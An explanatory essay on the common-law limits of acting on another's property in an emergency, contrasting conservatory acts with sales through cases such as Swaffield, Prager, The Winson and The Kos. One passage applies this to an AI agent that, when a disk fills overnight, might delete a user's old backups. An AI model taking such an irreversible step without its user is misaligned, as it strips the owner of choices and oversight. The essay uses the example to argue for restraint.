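# Preserving or disposing of another's property in an emergency: the legal limit and its counterpart in AI agents

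## What is the problem when an owner cannot be asked?

People often have charge of things that belong to somebody else, as when a carrier transports freight or a neighbour keeps a spare key. They normally ask the owner before doing anything unusual with the property. Several branches of law cover cases where the property is in danger and the owner cannot answer in time. Under all of them, the person on the spot has much more freedom to protect the property than to sell it, give it away or destroy it. Researchers have proposed similar limits for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act on a user's behalf.

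Two English cases illustrate the contrast. In *Great Northern Railway Co v Swaffield* (1874), a railway company carried a horse to a country station, where nobody collected it. The company lodged it in a livery stable for four months, while the owner refused to take it back except on his own terms, and then recovered the stable's charges from him. In *Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock Ltd* (1924), war prevented a dealer from delivering furs that the buyer had already paid for. The dealer sold them to someone else and pleaded necessity when the buyer asked for them after the war. The plea failed. According to LawTeacher's *Agency by Necessity Law*, the buyer had been willing to wait and the furs were gaining in value.

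Like the railway, the dealer could have stored the property, keeping the furs until the war ended and then billing the buyer. The cases differed in what each owner could still do afterwards. While the horse was in the stable, Mr Swaffield could still fetch it, sell it or leave it there, and he had lost only money. Once the dealer had resold the furs, the original buyer, who had paid for them, could only decide whether to sue.

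In this report, the *principal* is the person whose property or affairs are at stake, or simply the *owner* when the matter concerns goods. A *holder* is anyone in possession of another's goods, such as a carrier, a warehouse or a friend. Lawyers call the holder a *bailee* and the relationship *bailment*. An *intervener* is someone who acts in another's affairs without being asked. Lawyers in the civil-law tradition, which descends from Roman law and prevails in continental Europe, call that person the *gestor*. A holder usually owes the owner a duty of care already, whereas an intervener may be a stranger.

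The acts are of two kinds. A *conservatory act* keeps property or a right intact and leaves the principal's choices open. Common examples are storing, feeding and repairing. A *disposition*, such as a sale, gift or deletion, ends or transfers the principal's right or destroys the thing.

Whether an act preserves property or disposes of it does not depend on the physical size of the operation. In *China Pacific SA v Food Corpn of India (The Winson)* (1982), a ship carrying wheat to Bombay ran onto a reef in the South China Sea. Salvors took part of the cargo off into barges, carried it to Manila and stored it there, some on another vessel and some in a bonded warehouse. The operation was large and expensive, but all of it was conservatory, since the owners could still do whatever they liked with the wheat at the end. Selling a parcel of furs is a disposal, though it takes only a conversation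 and a signature. Conservatory acts can still be expensive for the owner, since storage charges may eat up much of what the goods are worth.

Some irreversible acts are lawful even when the person affected cannot be asked. In *Re F* (1989), a House of Lords case about medical treatment of a woman who could not consent to it, Lord Goff gave the example of a surgeon who amputates an unconscious railway passenger's limb to free him from the wreckage. The surgeon may do this because the amputation cannot wait for the passenger's answer. Lord Goff added that if a patient is only temporarily unconscious, the surgeon should do no more than the patient's interests reasonably require before the patient wakes, because the patient can then speak for himself about any further treatment.

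### Authority, expenses and liability

The common law, the judge-made law of England and the countries that adopted it, calls this kind of emergency power *agency of necessity*. An agent is someone who can act for another person, the principal, and typically make contracts that bind them. Agency of necessity is the authority to act in an emergency for a principal whom the agent cannot consult. It developed around ships. The law lecturer Tim Vollans recounts in *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity* that masters in foreign ports ran out of money and could not get word from home, and the courts let them pledge the ship or sell cargo to continue the voyage. The doctrine therefore allowed agents to dispose of property from the start, although they disposed of a part to save the venture as a whole.

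Judges and textbook writers have since used the phrase for three different questions, and much confusion comes from running them together.

One question is whether the actor can bind the principal to a third party. If a ship's master sells cargo under a true agency of necessity, the buyer gets good title and the cargo owner cannot undo the sale. Vollans calls this the "full" doctrine and points out that it is awkward for the buyer, because the sale is good only if the conditions of necessity really existed, including that the seller could not get instructions. The buyer cannot check this and may not rely on the seller's word for it.

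Another question is whether the actor can recover expenses. The general rule in English law, which Lord Justice Bowen laid down in 1886, is that spending money to preserve another's property does not by itself create a right to repayment, since people should not be put in debt without their knowledge. The main exception is for people who already hold the property. A carrier must still take reasonable care of goods in its possession after its contract ends, and the judges in the horse case thought it unjust to impose that duty without a right to recover the cost. In *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited* (2012), Lord Sumption remarked in the UK Supreme Court that the exceptions had become more important than the rule. He applied the same reasoning to shipowners who had lawfully ended a charter while the charterer's oil was still in their tanker. They had to look after the oil until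 the charterer took it back, and could charge for the 2.64 days this took.

The third question is whether the actor has committed a wrong. Interfering with another's goods without permission is normally unlawful, and dealing with them in a way that denies the owner's right, such as selling them without authority, is the wrong called *conversion*. Lord Goff said in the House of Lords that necessity can make interference with a person or property lawful, and he expressly set aside reimbursement as a separate matter.

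Suppose a storm tears open the roof of an absent owner's house, and a passer-by nails a tarpaulin over the hole. Under Lord Goff's principle, she has done nothing unlawful. Under Lord Justice Bowen's principle, she cannot make the owner pay for the tarpaulin. If she had ordered a new roof in the owner's name, the roofer would probably have had to seek payment from her. These results are consistent because they concern separate questions, namely whether she may act, whether she can recover her costs, and whether she can bind the owner to a contract.

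A sale is different because the questions of authority and liability largely merge. Selling goods means purporting to pass the owner's title to somebody else. The seller converts the goods unless they have authority to do that, in which case the sale counts as the owner's own. To escape liability, the fur dealer had to claim the power of an agent. The railway company did not need that power, because it had dealt with the stable on its own account and was asking only for its money back.

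### The conditions of agency of necessity

The usual requirements are a real emergency, no practicable way to get instructions, good faith in the principal's interest, and a reasonable act, though textbooks' lists differ a little. Thomson Reuters' *Law of Agency* (2021), an Australian text, lists four conditions: somebody has entrusted the property to the actor, the act or expense is commercially necessary, contacting the owner is impossible or extraordinarily difficult, and the actor proceeds in good faith in the owner's interest. Lord Goff gave two. There must be a necessity to act when it is not practicable to communicate with the person assisted, and the act must be one that a reasonable person would take in that person's best interests.

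The requirement of an emergency depends on the requirement that the actor cannot get instructions. Lord Goff thought that others may ordinarily act without the consent of a person of sound mind only in an emergency, because otherwise there would be time to ask. But he insisted that the principle is necessity, and that emergency is only a frequent cause of it. He cited the Roman institution of *negotiorum gestio*, the management of another's affairs, which presupposed an owner's long absence from home more than a sudden danger.

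He also observed that modern communications have overcome the difficulty shipmasters once had in reaching owners. Vollans attributes the doctrine's decline chiefly to the strict, narrow test courts use to decide whether an act was necessary, rather than to better communications. The two explanations are compatible, because if the owner can answer within the hour, very few acts are too urgent to wait for the answer.

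Good faith requires more than an act that happens to benefit the principal, as the High Court of Australia's *Burns Philp and Company Limited v Gillespie Brothers Proprietary Limited* (1947) shows. In February 1942 a ship carrying flour to Singapore was at Batavia, now Jakarta, when Singapore fell to the Japanese. The master could not unload, and he brought the ship back to Australia. The shipowner then charged the flour's owner for the return voyage. The flour's owner paid £795 under protest and sued to recover it. The shipowner's only defence was that the master had been an agent of necessity. A majority of the court rejected that defence because the master had sailed for the security of ship and cargo together, as one adventure, and not for the purpose of preserving the flour. In the UK Supreme Court, Lord Sumption was just as strict, saying that so far as the doctrine exists, the steps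 must be for the sole benefit of the cargo.

The Australian case also shows that it can be hard to tell whether there was "no way to get instructions". The navy had forbidden the use of the ship's radio. When the master asked on shore whether he could send a message to Sydney, an officer told him, wrongly, that the services were accepting no private messages. That might well excuse his silence at Batavia, but it does not explain why the flour's owner heard nothing when the ship reached Fremantle on 2 March, and learned only on the 5th, the day the ship left for Sydney, that the flour was on its way back.

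To judge reasonableness, the House of Lords relied on a test from an 1872 appeal to the Privy Council, then the final court for the British colonies. The act must be what a wise and prudent person would judge apparently best for the principal in the emergency, so a sensible choice meets the test even if it turns out badly. Nobody may step in when a more suitable person is available and willing, or act against the principal's known wishes.

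It is doubtful that all this amounts to one doctrine. The legal scholar Ian Brown questioned its unity in 1992. Lord Sumption cited the suggestion in *Goff & Jones*, the standard English work on unjust enrichment, that other principles now explain the cases better. Vollans finds the doctrine curiously incoherent and notes that until 1970 it covered even relations between husband and wife.

Thomson Reuters presents the railway company in the horse case as an agent who met all four conditions. Lord Sumption saw neither an emergency nor an agency, only a holder with a continuing duty of care and a right to its costs. His reading is better. The textbook's account is arguable for the first night, when nobody was at the station, but not for the four months that followed, because the company was in touch with the owner throughout and could not get a usable instruction from him.

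In the wheat case, the owners argued that they had never been out of contact, so there could be no necessity. Lord Diplock answered that the strict condition about communication applies when someone claims to bind the owner to a third party. When a holder claims only his own expenses, it is enough that the owner failed to give instructions. Lord Simon was content to confine the name "agency of necessity" to questions of binding the owner, since the law of bailment will often settle the rest. How far an actor may go with another's property therefore has to be worked out separately under the law on holders, agents and volunteers.

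### The same situation for an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a user's goal in steps it chooses itself. It acts through tools, which are commands that edit files, send messages, change a database or spend money. The user's instructions never cover everything, and the user is often away doing something else. Suppose a user tells an agent to move a firm's records to a new server overnight, and the disk fills up at three in the morning. The agent could pause the transfer, which would delay it by some hours, or delete old backups to make room, which may destroy the only good copy of something. Deleting them takes one short command, so here too the size of the act is no guide to its effect on the owner. The agent can message its user instantly, and the user will wake up, so it is closer to Lord Goff's surgeon than to a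 shipmaster months from home. The agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it for conversion or owe it storage charges. But like the surgeon and the shipmaster, it must decide which acts to take now and which to leave for the user.

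## When may a holder of goods act to keep them safe?

Someone who spends money, unasked, to save another person's property usually cannot get it back. The leading English authority, *Falcke v Scottish Imperial Insurance Co* (1886), concerned a life insurance policy. Its owner had mortgaged it, so a lender had first claim on its value and the owner kept only the right to recover it by paying off the loan. He later paid two annual premiums, which kept the policy from lapsing. When the policy was sold, he claimed the premiums from the proceeds ahead of the lender, and the Court of Appeal refused. Lord Justice Cotton said that a man who makes an unrequested payment on another's property gets no charge over that property. Lord Justice Bowen added the broader rule that the payment creates no debt either.

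Bowen's reason was that "Liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs". A lender might prefer to let a policy lapse, and it loses that choice if anyone who pays a premium can make it repay them. The result may still look harsh, because the lender had presumably gained from the payments.

Bowen said only that the spending creates no debt "standing alone", and judges had already accepted that a prior legal relationship could make a difference. In *In re Leslie; Leslie v French* (1883), Mr Justice Fry held that a stranger who pays the premiums on an insurance policy gets no claim on it, but that a lender who pays them to preserve its security may add the money to the borrower's debt. For goods, the most important relationship is bailment, because the bailee's duty of care may oblige it to spend money even when nobody has agreed to repay it.

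### Petroleum and a horse

In *Cargo ex Argos* (1873), the Privy Council decided a dispute over petroleum that the *Argos* had carried from London to Le Havre near the end of the Franco-Prussian war. The port was full of munitions and the authorities had forbidden ships to land anything flammable, so the master moved the petroleum into lighters (flat-bottomed barges) in the outer harbour. The shippers could apparently have collected it there, but they never presented the bill of lading, the document that entitled them to delivery. When the port authorities would not let him wait any longer, the master reloaded the petroleum and carried it back to London. The shipowners sued for the freight on the return voyage and won.

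The Privy Council reasoned that a ship's master may have a duty to act for the safety of the cargo in an accident or emergency, and that this duty entitles him to charge the cargo's owner for what he properly spends. The petroleum could not go ashore or stay where it was, so the master had authority to take it wherever he prudently thought most convenient for its owner. The judges treated this authority as an extension of the master's agency, and said that it would not have arisen if he could have obtained instructions.

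Lord Sumption, who reviewed the case in the UK Supreme Court in 2012, thought the language of agency did not fit. The master brought the goods home in his employers' ship because he had no reasonable alternative, and his employers then claimed payment for a service outside their contract. The master would have been acting as the shippers' agent if he had instead hired a lighterman or a warehouse in their name.

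The purpose of the voyage also matters, and the High Court of Australia distinguished *Cargo ex Argos* on that ground in the wartime flour case. The ship carrying the flour had goods aboard for more than a hundred consignees. The shipowner's contract would have let it charge for landing and storing the flour, but no term covered carrying it home. According to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, the trial judge had suggested that the shipowner might have claimed something in general average, the rule of sea law under which the owners of ship and cargo share the cost of saving the whole venture. That seems fairer where one act saves everybody's property.

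In *Great Northern Railway Co v Swaffield*, decided a year after the petroleum case, the owner was easy to find. According to Bedfordshire Archives' *Account*, the catalogue entry for his solicitor's bill, Samuel Swaffield was a farmer at Wootton who won in the county court at Biggleswade before the dispute went to the Court of Exchequer. His horse reached Sandy station late at night, and the company's contract to carry it ended the next day. Swaffield insisted that the company accept responsibility for all the storage and for delivering the horse to him. After four months the company took the horse to his farm and sued.

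The Court of Exchequer found for the company. Chief Baron Kelly said that the company's only alternative was to leave the horse at the station or on the high road, where it would be a danger to itself and others. Baron Pollock based his judgment on *Cargo ex Argos*, which counsel had not cited. He said that a continuing duty of care without a matching right to recover the cost would be "a manifest injustice".

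Kelly slightly overstated the point. The company could also have delivered the horse to the farm, as it eventually did, and could have run up a smaller bill by doing so sooner. But Swaffield had little reason to complain, because he could have stopped the charges any day by fetching his horse.

Scott's *Cases on Quasi-Contracts* (1905), an American collection for law students, places the case among payments made under compulsion to discharge an obligation, separate from benefits conferred without request. This helps to explain why the rule in *Falcke* does not apply. That rule protects owners from claims by people who choose to help, but the law already required the company to do what it did. The company's claim also did not depend on keeping the horse as security, since it had returned the horse before it sued.

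Having an animal in one's stable does not by itself create a right to be paid for its care, as a Rhode Island dispute of the 1960s shows. West bought a racehorse that turned out to be lame and sent it back, but the seller would not accept it, and the horse ended up at Howard Bailey's farm. According to Quimbee's *Bailey v. West*, a summary for law students, Bailey knew of the quarrel over the horse's ownership when it arrived, and West answered his first monthly bill by denying that the horse was his. Lexplug's *Bailey v. West Case Brief* draws from the state supreme court's decision the rule that someone who confers an unrequested benefit is a volunteer with no claim to compensation, especially if he knows that ownership is disputed. The railway company, by contrast, had received its horse from the owner under a contract.

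### Salvaged wheat in Manila

The House of Lords gave the fullest statement of the holder's right in *China Pacific S.A. v Food Corporation of India (Winson)* (1981), the case of the wheat stored in Manila. The *Winson* ran onto the North Danger reef on 21 January 1975 with a cargo of wheat for the Food Corporation of India, a state enterprise that bought food abroad. Rose's *From Bailment to Bailment* puts the full cargo at 37,100 tons and the reef at 420 miles from Manila. The next day, professional salvors signed on with the shipowner and the cargo owner on the usual terms of "no cure, no pay". Between February and April they brought 15,429 tonnes of wheat to Manila in six loads. Fighting between North and South Vietnamese forces then stopped the work, and the ship became a total loss with the rest of the wheat still on board.

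The salvors had no storage of their own in Manila, and wheat spoils quickly in the open, so they had to hire the vessel and the warehouse space. Everyone agreed that the wheat had to go under cover, that the storage was suitable and that the price was reasonable. The Food Corporation accepted that it had to pay from 24 April, when the shipowner abandoned the voyage, but refused to pay the $110,982 that had built up between 10 February and that date. It argued that the shipowner had the immediate right to possess the wheat until the voyage ended, so the shipowner should pay if anybody should. The trial judge found for the salvors, the Court of Appeal reversed his decision, and the House of Lords restored it.

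The parties had argued the case on the basis that the salvage of each load ended when it reached Manila. Lord Diplock reasoned that the salvors then remained bailees, though unpaid. They had to take the same care of the wheat as a person of ordinary prudence would take of his own property, and would have owed damages if they had left it in the rain. Because they fulfilled this duty, they had a matching right to recover their reasonable expenses from the owner. Lord Diplock accepted that a mere stranger cannot make an owner pay for an unwanted benefit, but he held that this principle does not apply to someone whose existing legal relationship with the owner obliges him to preserve the goods. The Food Corporation was liable even though the shipowner also had rights over the wheat, because the salvors had undertaken duties to each of them separately.

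This reasoning did not rely on agency of necessity. Lord Diplock reserved the strict conditions of that doctrine for claims that the owner was bound to a third party. The salvors had hired the vessel and the warehouse space in their own names, so if they had failed to pay, the warehouse would have sued them and not the Food Corporation.

There is good reason to be stricter about letting a holder bind the owner to a third party than about making the owner reimburse the holder. A bound owner has to deal with someone he never chose, on terms he never saw, and may face obligations that are not yet due. Reimbursement covers a past expense, and a court can check whether it was reasonable.

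Because the claim rested on bailment, the salvors also did not have to show that there was an emergency or that the owner was out of reach. The Food Corporation knew throughout that its wheat was in store. When the salvors wrote to its solicitors asking it to take delivery, they received no answer. Lord Sumption later explained that this silence was enough because, if the Food Corporation had given an instruction, the salvors could have complied with it and had no further responsibility.

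"Necessity" in these cases therefore means only that the holder has a duty to look after the goods and cannot perform it without loss or expense. This can be true without an accident, so long as the goods need keeping and the owner will not take them. The owner's wishes still govern, because Lord Diplock relied on the absence of any contrary instructions. If the Food Corporation had told the salvors not to pay for storage, they probably could not have charged it for storing the wheat.

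### A tanker that had to wait

In *The Kos* (2012), the UK Supreme Court considered whether a holder may charge for keeping goods when its own decision ended the contract. Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, had chartered the tanker *Kos* for three years from 2006. It failed to pay the hire for June 2008, and on 2 June the shipowners used their contractual right to withdraw the ship. The tanker was at Angra dos Reis, Brazil, with one parcel of Petrobras's cargo on board and another still to come. Petrobras asked the shipowners to change their minds, but they would do so only at the market rate, which Lord Mance gave as $158,864 a day, compared with $45,000 under the charter.

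On the evening of 3 June Petrobras gave in and said it would arrange to take the cargo back, and unloading finished early on 5 June. The ship had waited 2.64 days, but would have needed to wait only one if Petrobras had started at once. The delay came to about $419,000 at the market rate, compared with about $119,000 at the old charter rate.

The Court of Appeal had allowed the shipowners to recover only the cost of the fuel they burned in unloading. It rejected their bailment claim because the conditions for an agency of necessity were missing. The Supreme Court disagreed. Lord Sumption found the same facts that had decided the wheat case. The shipowners had received the cargo under a contract that ended while they still had it, and their duty to look after it continued. Their only reasonable option was to keep it until they could unload it where the ship lay. Petrobras argued that they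 had "voluntarily assumed" possession, but the cargo was in their ship because Petrobras had put it there.

Petrobras's better argument was that the shipowners had ended the charter by choice and for profit, and so should bear the cost. Both lower courts had given this argument weight. Lord Sumption replied that the contract gave the shipowners a right to withdraw, and that their reasons for using it were irrelevant. He was surely right that the duty of care did not depend on those reasons, since the cargo would have needed the same attention if the charter had expired.

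The argument is stronger against the amount. Lord Mance, who decided the case on bailment alone, refused to apply a charter clause requiring Petrobras to indemnify the shipowners for the consequences of obeying its orders. One of his objections was that this would compensate the shipowners for missing the risen market, a loss they could not claim as damages. Yet the bailment claim brought them the same sum, because Petrobras did not dispute that waiting had cost them the market rate. Lord Mance declined to say whether that concession was correct. Lord Sumption thought that the lost use of the ship was a true cost even though the shipowners had not paid it to anyone. He added that Lord Diplock's approval of *Cargo ex Argos*, in which shipowners had charged for their own ship's services, suggested that the principle covered payment for a holder's own facilities. But he did not decide the question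 either. A holder can certainly recover what it reasonably pays a warehouse, and can probably charge market rates for its own space and time, though that right is less settled.

Pardey (2012), in *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A (Respondent) v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited (Appellant)*, describes the court as unanimous on bailment and notes that the shipowners did not need to establish exceptional circumstances or an agency of necessity. That is fair, since no Justice doubted the principle, but only Lord Mance needed bailment to reach his result. Lord Sumption, with whom Lord Walker agreed, had already found for the shipowners under the indemnity clause and said that discussing bailment was strictly unnecessary. He discussed it partly because he thought a coherent legal system should give the same answer by either route. Lord Phillips adopted Lord Sumption's reasons and wrote separately only about the clause.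 Lord Clarke expressly supported both grounds.

### How much may the holder spend?

The holder may recover only reasonable expenses, but it is hard to tell from these cases when an expense becomes unreasonable. In the wheat case the Food Corporation accepted that the charges were reasonable, and Petrobras accepted the market rate as the measure of the shipowners' cost. The disputed storage in Manila works out at about $7 per tonne, almost certainly a small part of the wheat's value.

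The best available measure of what a holder may spend is Lord Diplock's test of what a person of ordinary prudence would do to preserve his own property. Such a person would not normally pay £600 to store furniture worth £200. A holder who did so for an absent owner would therefore probably have trouble recovering the whole bill, unless the holder knew the owner had a special reason to want the furniture. On this reading, the duty to preserve the goods and the right to recover the expense have the same limit, so a holder who stops spending when a careful owner would stop has not broken its duty.

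Lord Justice Bowen's rule still applies to people with no prior connection to the goods. A neighbour who pays an absent friend's overdue warehouse charges cannot claim the money back, though many civil-law systems would be more generous to her. The warehouse, however, can claim its reasonable costs even after its contract has ended. It is uncomfortable that English law repays the person who had to help but not the one who helped out of kindness. The defence is that owners choose, directly or through an agent, who holds their goods, but do not choose whether a neighbour helps them.

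Bowen's worry about forced liability still applies when the claimant is a holder. An owner may receive a reasonable bill for preserving something he would rather have lost. For example, a farmer might well prefer losing an old horse to paying four months of livery charges. The holder also does not share the risk as a salvor does under "no cure, no pay", because Lord Diplock attached no such condition to the right to expenses. The claim depends on what the holder reasonably spent, whatever the owner gained. Lord Sumption thought that the shipowners in *The Kos* might also have had a claim in unjust enrichment, though not necessarily for the same sum.

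The owners in all four cases could easily have ended their liability by taking the goods back, so the judges hardly seem to have forced it on them. Swaffield could have collected his horse and the Food Corporation its wheat. The shippers of the petroleum could apparently have met the lighters at Le Havre. Petrobras's delay in accepting the withdrawal added 1.64 days to the tanker's wait, or about $260,000 at the market rate.

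An owner who really is out of reach is in a different position. Suppose a traveller leaves a trunk with a carrier and then spends a year ill abroad. She does not know that the storage charges are growing and could not stop them if she did. None of the four cases involved such an owner, although the language in *Cargo ex Argos* would cover one. The test of ordinary prudence gives her some protection, because the carrier should not keep spending more than the trunk justifies. But the carrier still has the trunk, and if it can neither keep paying nor throw the trunk away, it will want to sell it.

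## When may a holder of goods sell them?

The carrier with the traveller's trunk probably has a *lien* on it, a right to keep the goods until their owner pays what she owes on them. *Bailees — Power of Sale — Liens*, a note Lister wrote as a law student in New Brunswick, Canada, cites an English judge's 1802 definition of a lien as only a right to retain another person's property until that person meets certain demands. This does not include a right to sell. A litigant complained in 1860 that the rule left the goods useless to both sides. The complaint was fair, but the rule remained. A carrier whose bill goes unpaid for a year can refuse to hand over the trunk, but it cannot sell the trunk unless a contract, a statute or a court order allows the sale, or unless it can show necessity.

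### Why an honest sale is still conversion

Good faith is no defence for someone who converts goods by selling them. In *Barker v Furlong* (1891), somebody sent furniture to auction without the knowledge of the executors entitled to it. The auctioneer sold part of it, not knowing that the sender lacked title. The judge held him liable for the pieces he sold, because he had taken them into his custody and handed them over, intending the buyers to become the owners. The executors made no claim over the pieces he returned unsold.

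In a later case, an auctioneer failed to sell stolen goods and gave them back to the person who had brought them in. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Auctioneers not liable if no sale*, he was not liable to the true owner, provided that he had acted in good faith and did not know of the owner's claim. So good faith can protect someone who holds another's goods and returns them to the person who brought them in, but not someone who sells them.

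This rule is hard on auctioneers, who can't investigate the history of everything they sell. The argument for it is that the owner loses the same thing whether or not the seller was honest, and had no chance to prevent the sale. The auctioneer could at least have questioned the client, and may be able to claim against the client afterwards.

A holder who sells also ends the arrangement under which he had the goods. This matters because an owner generally needs an immediate right to possession to sue for conversion, and one who has let goods out for a period may not have it. Estates Gazette reported a dispute in which a dishonest customer put a car into an auction while still paying a finance company for it by instalments. The auctioneers argued that the company could not sue them because it had no immediate right to the car. They lost, because that right arises as soon as the holder does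 something wholly inconsistent with the contract.

### What a successful plea of necessity changes

Suppose the carrier sells the trunk at auction for £40, and it is worth £100 when the traveller comes home. If the carrier had no authority to sell, the traveller can claim the £100 from the carrier or the auctioneer. She can usually also claim the trunk from the buyer, because the carrier had no title to pass on. If the carrier can show necessity, the law treats the sale as her own. The buyer keeps the trunk, the auctioneer is not liable, and she gets the £40, less whatever the carrier can properly charge her. If the buyer has not paid yet, she can claim the price from him directly. Geva, in *Authority of Sale and Privity of Contract*, argues that this claim rests on her ownership of the goods, not on any contract with the buyer.

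Necessity therefore moves the whole loss from the seller to the owner. A seller who acted sensibly but sold a little too early still bears all of it. The parties may not learn for years which of them bears the loss, because a court has to decide what the seller knew and could have done on the day of the sale. Vollans calls this a paradox, because the doctrine was meant to give the parties immediate certainty.

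These consequences give judges good reason to be strict. The owner had no say in the sale, and if the plea succeeds she is left with a price someone else accepted. But the seller can nearly always wait.

### Butter, tomatoes and fruit

The standard example of a justified sale is *Sims & Co v Midland Railway Co* (1913), in which the court upheld a railway company's sale of butter delayed by a strike. Citing this case, Lister adds to the usual conditions of agency of necessity that the goods had to be perishable, and notes that the power may have belonged only to carriers.

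The seller must also have been unable to get the owner's instructions. Under Lister's version of this condition, it is enough that the instructions could not have arrived before the butter went off, even if the owner was at home and easy to find. Every alternative to selling must also have been too slow or too costly. If the company could have sent the butter on a working line, or put it into a cold store at a modest price, it would have been much harder to argue that it had to sell.

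*Springer v Great Western Railway Co* (Lloyd's Law Reports, 1920), which the Court of Appeal decided a few years later, shows that a sale of perishable goods can still be wrongful. The company was carrying tomatoes from Jersey to London by way of Weymouth when bad weather delayed the ship and a strike then delayed the unloading. Some of the tomatoes were already bad, and the company doubted that they would reach London in a fit state, so it sold them locally. The judges accepted that carriers could have a right to sell delayed perishable goods, but decided against the company because it could have asked the owner what to do and had not.

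The company had reason to sell, since tomatoes rot, and the owner might well have told it to do so if he had heard the news. But he could also have sent his own lorry to Weymouth, found a better buyer there, or gambled on the London market. Even when a sale looks inevitable, the owner still has an interest in deciding where it happens and at what price. The company could have sent him a message and let him make those decisions.

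In *Lippmann v Brown*, a New York case of 1904, fruit arrived in poor condition, and the people who received it tried to save what they could without instructions. The court's opinion, in Counsel Stack's *Lippmann v. Brown*, applies the rule that a person's acts bind the principal if he does them fairly in an emergency, and gives a good-faith effort to save perishing property as an example. The plaintiffs had done all that anyone could expect of them. The defendant admitted under cross-examination that, if he had known the state of the fruit, he would have wanted it sold to the best advantage rather than put in cold storage.

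That admission is a reason not to assume that storage is always better for the owner. Cold storage slows decay but can't reverse it, and every day of it costs money. A merchant who pays to chill overripe fruit may end up with a bill and no fruit. In such a case a sale saves most of the value, while storage keeps the owner's choices open only until the fruit spoils. The court mentioned the admission as an additional point and did not rest its decision on it. This is sensible, because an owner's preference after the event is weak evidence of what a reasonable person should have done beforehand, and most owners who sue will recall wanting something other than what was done.

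Justified sales usually involve perishable goods, but perishability may not be a strict requirement. According to Vollans, courts normally look for perishable goods and an existing contract between the parties, yet they have sometimes applied the doctrine where one or both were missing. For example, under their old power to sell cargo to pay for the rest of a voyage, shipmasters did not have to choose perishable cargo. Still, something of the owner's was usually in real danger if the master did nothing.

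### Furs in wartime

The dealer in *Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock Ltd*, the fur case described earlier, had a much better excuse for not asking his customer than the railway company had in the tomato case, because the customer was in Romania and the war had cut off communication. The judge, Mr Justice McCardie, was willing to apply agency of necessity beyond shipmasters and carriers, and said in his judgment that "An expanding society demands an expanding common law". He nevertheless found that the sale had not been necessary. The furs would have kept in cold storage at a cost that was small compared with their value, and since prices were rising, even a buyer who cared only about money would have been better off waiting.

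McCardie also found that the dealer had not acted in good faith. This finding is connected to the first, because the easier goods are to store, the harder it is to believe that someone sold them for the owner's sake. An agent acting in the buyer's interests had no reason to sell goods that were cheap to keep and rising in value. A dealer who had already been paid once had an obvious reason to sell them again at a higher price, especially if he thought the first buyer might never come back. It is also easier for a court to establish what storage would have cost than to prove a motive.

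### Furniture and a car

In *Sachs v Miklos* (1948), Miklos had agreed in 1940 to store Sachs's furniture in her house for free. By 1943 she needed the room. According to Lister, she got an address for Sachs from his bank manager, wrote to him twice and tried more than once to telephone him, but her letters came back. She then sent the furniture to auctioneers, who sold it for £15. Sachs asked for it in 1946 and sued when he could not get it back. The Court of Appeal held both Miklos and the auctioneers liable in conversion. There had been no emergency and the furniture was not perishable, so they could not be agents of necessity.

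Miklos is the most sympathetic defendant in these cases. She had stored Sachs's furniture as a favour for three years, and she had tried harder to reach him than the railway company tried to reach the owner of the tomatoes. But the furniture was in no danger in her house, and it would have been in no danger in a warehouse. She needed the room, which was a good reason for her to get rid of the furniture but did not give Sachs any reason to want it sold.

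In *Munro v Willmott* (1949), the licensee of an inn let a man leave a car in the yard, where it stayed for nearly three years. It got in the way of drivers using the yard, particularly the St John Ambulance Corps, which rented a garage on the premises. The licensee could not trace the owner, so he spent £85 on repairs and had the car auctioned for £105, less £5 commission. Mr Justice Lynskey held that if agency of necessity could apply at all to goods stored on premises, it could apply only in an emergency that made it necessary to dispose of them. There had been no such emergency, so the licensee was liable. The *New Zealand Law Journal* summarised the case in the issue that opens with *Legal Aid and Advice* (1949).

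Blocking ambulances is serious, and the licensee had more than his own convenience to consider. But the ambulances needed only an empty yard, and towing the car to a field would have cleared the yard as well as selling it.

The judge measured the owner's loss by the car's value at the date of judgment, £120, subtracted what the repairs had added to that value, and awarded the owner £35. The licensee received £100 from the sale and paid £85 for repairs and £35 in damages, so before legal costs he was £20 worse off than if he had never touched the car. If his plea had succeeded, he would presumably have owed the owner only the £15 left from the sale after the repairs.

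The licensee repaired and sold the car without permission. The sale made him liable, but the repairs reduced what he had to pay. Part of the reason for this allowance must be that the owner would otherwise have received damages for a better car than the one he had left. The allowance means that an owner who complains of an unauthorised sale cannot also keep the benefit of work that the seller did on the goods beforehand. It does not establish that the licensee could have charged for the repairs if he had returned the car instead of selling it.

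### Abandoned goods and court orders

Someone in the licensee's position may think that an owner who disappears for three years has given up the property. If the owner has, the holder need not plead necessity, because the owner has no right left for a sale to infringe. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted such an argument in a dispute about equipment in a derelict plant. The owner had not answered letters, and the state of the plant could well have led the defendant to think he had abandoned it. The court found that he had in fact done so and dismissed his action.

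Abandonment is risky for a holder to rely on because it depends on the owner's intentions, and silence is poor evidence of these. Sachs did not answer letters because they never reached him, and he came back for his furniture. In wartime, a man could be missing from his last address for many reasons. A holder who treats silence as abandonment will be right in many cases, but will owe the full value of the goods if the owner had not abandoned them.

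The safer course is to ask a judge to order the sale. Some holders now have statutory powers, but courts have also long had a general power to order a sale during a lawsuit. The rule that Lister discusses covers goods that are perishable, likely to suffer from being kept, or desirable to sell at once for any other "just and sufficient reason". Judges have used it to order the sale of company shares and of a horse that was expensive to feed and that neither party wanted. The judge in the horse case said he would certainly not have made the order if the horse had been valuable and either side had particularly cared about it. In 1950 the English Court of Appeal ordered the sale of a filly whose owner had plainly been reluctant to do anything to recover her.

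These judges accepted a reason for selling that would not have helped a holder who sold on his own initiative. The cost of keeping the horse was using up its value, though the horse itself was not deteriorating, and neither party would have gained from waiting. Miklos might have made a similar argument to a judge in 1943, and so might the traveller's carrier once the storage bill approached the value of the trunk.

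A sale by court order ends the owner's rights as completely as any other sale. A court with nothing to gain from the sale decides whether to allow it beforehand, rather than years afterwards. The holder and the buyer therefore both know their legal position, which removes the uncertainty that troubled Vollans. The procedure can also be used when the owner has vanished. Lister suggests that the holder should sue for the storage charges, get permission to advertise notice of the claim and, if nobody comes forward, apply for a sale with sworn evidence. He takes this from a case in which the judge would not order the sale of a foreign ship until the claimants had sworn to the grounds of their claim and to the fact that nobody had appeared for the ship.

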